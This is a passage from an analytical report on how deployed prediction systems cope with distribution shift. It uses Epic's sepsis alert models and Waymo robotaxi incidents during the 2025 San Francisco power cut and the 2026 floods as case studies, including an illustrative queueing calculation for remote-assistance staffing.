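Measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained version 2 silently on 198,494 encounters and scored it against three standard definitions. The same predictions for the same patients gave an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. A hospital that compares its own result with a published one could mistake a difference in definitions for distribution shift.

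### Which strategy suits a hospital with no data

In *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026) studied 216,536 intensive-care stays from three datasets, MIMIC-IV (one US hospital), eICU (many US hospitals) and HiRID (one Swiss hospital). They trained models on one dataset and tested them on another, with varying amounts of data from the target dataset.

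The researchers also measured the shift between each pair of collections in 48 features, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and two reasonable measures ranked the pairs in opposite ways. In tests for statistical significance, the two US collections differed the most, with 29 features that differed on every summary statistic, compared with 18 or 19 between each US collection and the Swiss one. But only seven features had a medium or large difference between the US collections, compared with 16 and 18 for the Swiss-American pairs. The US collections are the two largest, and a significance test can detect smaller differences when it has more data.

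The best strategy depended on how many stays were available from the target:

| Stays from the target hospital | Strategy that did best |
|---|---|
| None | Using an outside model unchanged (the only option) |
| Up to 8,000 | Retraining all of an outside model on the local data |
| 8,000 to 32,000 | Domain adaptation, which trains on both sets of data and penalizes differences in how the model represents them |
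| More than 32,000 | Training on both sets of data together, or on local data alone |

Adjusting only a model's final layers, a common shortcut, consistently did worse than the best methods. These rankings are averages over four pairs of collections and three types of neural network, and the researchers chose the size limits themselves, so the rankings are weak evidence for a hospital near one of those limits.

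A hospital with no data has to use another institution's model unchanged. In this study, such models had an AUC of 0.60 to 0.69, compared with 0.70 to 0.77 for models trained on all the target's data. They are a poor basis for live alerts, but can still be better than models trained on very little local data. One type of network had an AUC of only 0.57 when trained on about 1,200 Swiss stays, compared with 0.69 when trained on eICU and used unchanged.

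Choosing the outside model carefully may improve performance somewhat. *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock* found that training on several datasets together made a model more robust across them. A sensible plan for such a hospital is to pick a model trained at many sites, run it silently while collecting outcomes, and retrain it before showing anyone an alert. Tranchellini and colleagues expect large gains from even a few hundred local cases. However, a unit with 1,000 stays a year would need eight years to collect the 8,000 required for the next category.

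### A size known only afterwards

In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 cases, the weekly share of patients with an alert from the Epic model stayed between 8.5% and 9.6%. Someone using those figures to choose a radius in February 2020 could not have predicted from them that the share would reach 21%.

The alert counts give a lower bound on the size of the shift after the fact. The probability of an alert rose by about 11 percentage points, so the total variation distance between patients before and during the first wave was at least about 0.11. It could have been far larger, because patients may have changed in ways that did not affect the alerts. Monitoring of this kind can show that a shift has exceeded some size, but it cannot set an upper limit on the shift.

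The steps hospitals took in practice did not require a limit on the size of the shift. Finlayson and colleagues recommend running a model silently at a new site before using it, monitoring its inputs, outputs and accuracy, making it easy for clinicians to report problems, and deactivating the model if necessary. At Michigan, the hospital acted on nurses' complaints without waiting for a measurement of the model's accuracy.

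Switching a model off means abstaining for every patient at once, and a hospital loses more by doing this when the model is more useful. Michigan lost little by switching off Version 1, which had correctly flagged about 22 patients in 1,000, some of whom the doctors would have recognised anyway. Some models can instead abstain for individual patients. COMPOSER, which Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) describe in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, labels unfamiliar cases "indeterminate" and makes no prediction for them.

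Slow changes are harder to notice than a pandemic. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, the model raised seven more false alarms than it had in 2008–2010 and missed one more case of sepsis, an increase that a nurse is unlikely to notice.

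Regular accuracy checks can detect such changes if there are enough cases. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC every week for almost six months and detected no drift. The whole health system had about 240 sepsis cases a week, which gives a weekly AUC near 0.89 a margin of error of roughly 0.03. The two hospitals in the system's smallest category, which serve rural or isolated areas, had about four cases a week between them. A weekly AUC for those two would have a margin of around 0.2, so it could miss a serious failure.

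Someone must also be responsible for responding. Liu argues that the Michigan validation contradicted Epic's claims but that neither the company nor the hospitals had to respond by any particular date. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, according to Epic figures reported in the 2026 validation.

### What observation cannot establish

Once an alert is live, it can affect the outcomes that researchers use to judge it. The 2026 validation counts a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do so. A false alarm could then be recorded as a success. The researchers found that sepsis rates did not change after the switch to version 2, which is reassuring, but version 1 was already prompting clinicians before the switch.

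Effects on survival are even harder to establish. Liu describes a study of another system, TREWS, in which mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts fastest on well-staffed wards or for patients with obvious symptoms, and those patients might have done better anyway. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* reports a 17% relative fall in sepsis deaths after two emergency departments began using COMPOSER, but the figure comes from a quality-improvement programme and does not isolate the effect of abstaining on unfamiliar cases.

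*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reviews a randomised trial of 598 patients in which an alert combined with a message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Because the trial was randomised, it is good evidence that alerts can speed up treatment, but it was not designed to test what happens when the patient population changes.

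These studies also cannot show how a method that no hospital was using would have performed on the wards. Nobody compared the Epic model in April 2020 with a DRO model or a stable predictor running on the same wards. Researchers could replay the stored records through such a model and count its alerts and errors, but they could not learn whether nurses would have trusted it or which patients would have been treated sooner. The 2021 study covers 24 hospitals, but they all went through the same pandemic, so a method that did well in the replay would have passed only one test of a large shift.

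## Incident reports from robotaxis

A hospital can switch off a sepsis model and leave the decisions to its doctors, but a driverless car has nobody on board to take over, so switching off a fleet means getting hundreds of cars off the road safely. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has had to do this several times since December 2025. Each time, the danger was a familiar kind, a power cut or a flood, but nobody knew beforehand how large it would be.

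### The operational design domain

The operational design domain of an automated vehicle is the conditions in which its maker has approved it to drive, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Waymo uses the phrase "approved scope of operation" in its filings for much the same thing. Like an uncertainty set, the domain bounds the shift. Robust training tries to keep the loss low everywhere inside the bound, while a design domain keeps the car from going outside it.

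Waymo (2019) opened a post about weather with a family joke in which a father asks "How do we drive on the ice?" and his children answer "We don't!" Not driving on ice works however bad the ice is, so nobody has to estimate the size of the shift. But someone has to know about the ice before the car is on it, and the car needs a safe place to stop.

### The power cut of 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. The outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later at about 130,000 customers, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025).

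Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But a car sometimes sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that its plan is safe. The outage caused a spike in these requests, the staff fell behind, and cars waiting for an answer added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service, directed the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

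The cars had handled the outage well at first. At a March 2026 city hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director said the overload came as the outage continued into the evening. The utility's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. Waymo also didn't cancel trips in progress, because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations.

Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, among just over 800 cars. Each lasted at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The city's transport authority, SFCTA, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to be counting stoppages, since some cars stopped more than once.

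City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller waited on hold for 53 minutes. SFCTA reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo says its own crews or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars and first responders moved two more, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

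### A queue with a common cause

A calculation illustrates how a fallback can work well for months and then fail within an hour. According to Waymo (2026), about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The calculation's other assumptions are invented.

Suppose all 3,000 cars are on the road, each drives for an hour between requests, and each request takes an agent one minute. About 50 agents are then busy on average. If the requests are independent, the number in progress usually stays within about √50, or 7, of that average, so 70 agents are almost always enough. With 70 agents, a request has about a 1 in 200 chance of having to wait, according to Erlang C, the standard formula for such queues.

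Now suppose a power cut affects 800 of the cars, and each drives only ten minutes between requests. Those cars would need 73 agents, and the other 2,200 would need 36 more. With only 70 agents, the backlog grows until so many cars are standing still that new requests slow to the rate the agents can handle.

| Illustrative situation | Agents needed on average | Wait with 70 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 49 | Almost none |
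| Power cut, affected cars drive 10 minutes between requests | 109 | About 10 minutes |
| The same, but their requests take 2 minutes each | 169 | About 24 minutes |
| Power cut, affected cars drive 30 minutes between requests | 62 | A few seconds |

In the second row, the affected cars are stopped about half the time. About 670 cars are waiting at any moment, and roughly 300 of them are in places that still have power, because all the cars share the same agents.

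Growth can make this problem worse. A fleet ten times as large would need only about 560 agents to keep the chance of a wait at 1 in 200 on an ordinary day. Its spare capacity would be 12% of the average workload, compared with 40% for the smaller fleet, so a smaller share of its cars could overload it. A company that assumes requests are independent will see the lower spare capacity as greater efficiency.

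The calculation keeps the number of agents fixed, although Waymo says it can add more when demand rises. It also leaves out how cars affect each other. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who writes for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noticed images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, which staff may have to free in a particular order. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* also suggests that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. The abstention guarantees that assign a fixed penalty to each refusal do not cover this case, because a stopped car does more harm when hundreds of others have stopped too.

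### Criticism of the fallback, and Waymo's changes

Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the failure "entirely foreseeable". Waymo replied that an outage this large was a unique challenge, and that its confirmation checks had worked during smaller ones. Both can be right, because anyone could foresee that traffic signals would sometimes lose power, and Waymo had prepared for that, but not for so many dark signals at once. A design domain that describes the conditions a single car may encounter does not limit how many cars encounter those conditions at the same time.

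Waymo could have found this weakness without predicting the size of the outage. In the illustrative queue, the 70 agents reach their limit when the power cut affects about 280 cars, and a drill could find the corresponding number for the real system. Matthew Wansley, a law professor, had argued in an October 2025 paper that regulators should make robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies.

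Smith objects mainly to where the cars stopped. Under SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, a Level 4 vehicle must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" without human help. Smith wants the standard to set minimum requirements for this condition. He argues that a car that just pauses in an active lane while it waits for advice, in a way a human driver would not, may belong in Level 3, where a person has to be ready to take over.

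After the outage, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". The cars presumably now send fewer requests to remote staff, as in the last row of the table, and so make more decisions without a human check. Waymo says the 7,000 crossings passed without incident, which is somewhat reassuring. If the crossings were independent, they would rule out an incident rate above about 1 in 2,300 with 95% confidence. But they all took place during one outage, and remote staff had confirmed some of the decisions.

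Waymo also says it has improved its staffing for major incidents, but at the hearing it would not say how many people it had added. City officials asked it to connect its software to their notices about areas to avoid, but its representative would not commit to that. Since 1 July 2026, a state law has required operators to let first responders reach a human within 30 seconds.

### The San Antonio flood

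On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to Waymo's filing with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood washed the car into a creek (Texas Public Radio, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*, 2026). Nobody was hurt.

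FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two flash flood warnings were in force in the area that day. Waymo therefore had two sources of information about the danger, its own sensors and the weather service, and neither kept the car out of the water. The filing describes the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, and gives no cause. The software may have weighed the danger of the water against the risk of stopping suddenly in fast traffic.

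Waymo restricted its whole fleet the same day. Four days later, its safety board decided on a formal recall of 3,791 vehicles. No car had to return to a garage, because Waymo owns them all and had already applied the interim remedy. Restricting a model is much slower when its users are separate organisations, as with the first Epic sepsis model.

Waymo's interim remedy narrowed the design domain by using weather-based controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. The final remedy was still under development in May, and NHTSA required Waymo to describe it in an amended report (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026). Waymo resumed service in San Antonio in September with better flood detection and faster weather alerts, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after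 April flooding incident* (2026). It is unclear whether those updates are the final remedy.

### When the warning comes too late

The interim limits failed in Atlanta a month after Waymo introduced them. On 20 May a storm flooded streets before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood alert, which was one of Waymo's triggers. An empty car got stuck before the other triggers could take effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*.

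Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, was riding in another Waymo car, which got stuck three times. AJC (2026) reports that the car once drove into a flooded road at normal speed, which suggests that this time it had not detected the water or had badly underestimated it. Remote staff had to reverse the car out of the water twice. Waymo then halted service in Atlanta and three Texas cities, in addition to San Antonio.

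The newspaper also asked how a car would respond to a flood from a burst water main, and Waymo did not answer. A limit based on weather cannot keep a car away from such a flood, so the car would have to detect the water and stop on its own.

Waymo's robotaxis caused problems by stopping during a storm in San Francisco on 18 November 2026. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes two incidents. At about 10:20 a.m., a car stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use. Elsewhere in the city, a rider reported that his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half and that he could no longer reach support.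 Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m.

The rider guessed that too many people were calling at once. If so, the fallback had again failed from a common cause, eleven months after the power cut. But this is one passenger's explanation, and riders and cars may have separate support staff.

Five days later, Waymo paused service in advance. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the Bay Area pause began at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November because heavy rain and exceptionally high tides were forecast. City officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel. Pausing in advance prevents cars from stalling in the road, but it cancels rides even if the storm turns out to be mild. At the February rate of 400,000 rides a week, pausing the whole fleet for a day would cancel about 57,000 rides. Riders in San Antonio had no service for five months.

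### Too much stopping and too little

In the power cut, the cars stopped for help more often than the staff could handle, although they could apparently have crossed most of the intersections without it. Preventing this required more capacity or fewer requests. In San Antonio, the car did not stop when it had good reason to, and it needed to respond differently to something it had already detected. Better recognition of unfamiliar conditions would not have prevented either failure. Better detection might have helped most in Atlanta.

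The two incidents also needed opposite remedies. After the power cut, Waymo changed its software so that cars would hesitate less, whereas after the flood it made them avoid more situations. A single setting for caution could not have fixed both problems, because more caution would have lengthened the queue in San Francisco and less would have sent more cars into the water in Texas. Waymo had to decide separately for each hazard how cautious the cars should be, which it can do only for hazards it has thought of or already met.

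Even then, a fix may not cover the next variation. Earlier in 2026 Waymo had stopped driving on freeways because of a problem with construction zones. It updated the software to recognise them better and began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In November California temporarily barred its cars from freeways after several incidents, including one in which three cars entered an active construction zone. Waymo said the incidents involved no crashes or injuries. It then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they could enter closed freeway lanes or fail to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

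### Crashes per mile

Incident reports cannot be used to calculate failure rates, because people film a car that is stuck in a flood but not one that turns around in time, and nobody has published how many miles robotaxis drive in floods or power cuts. The reports also rely heavily on Waymo's account. At the March hearing, the company declined to say how long its stalled cars had blocked traffic.

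Crash rates are much more favourable. According to Waymo's own comparison, its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death in San Francisco than human drivers do. Pausing during storms could overstate the difference, because the human figure includes crashes in bad weather, but only by a little. The US Department of Transportation estimates that weather contributes to 21% of crashes. Even if Waymo never drove in bad weather, removing all of those crashes from the human figure would leave a reduction of about 85%, assuming that the national share applies to serious crashes in San Francisco.

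Robotaxis can have a low average crash rate and a high rate in rare conditions. Suppose one mile in a thousand involves a flood or a similar hazard, and robotaxis crash on those miles at 20 times the average human rate. If their rate on all other miles is a tenth of the human average, the overall reduction is still 88%. No evidence suggests that the risk in floods is this high, but we could not rule it out from the average alone.

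Crash rates also leave out the ambulance's 40-minute wait, because it involved no collision. Measuring that kind of harm would require counting citywide disruptions instead of miles. Besides the December power cut and the November flood, Barmann mentions traffic problems on the Fourth of July that Waymo cars made worse. That makes three events in San Francisco in eleven months. At four million miles a week, the whole fleet would have driven about 190 million miles in that time. That is a lot of data on ordinary crashes, but three events are too few to estimate how often such disruptions will happen or how large the next one could be.
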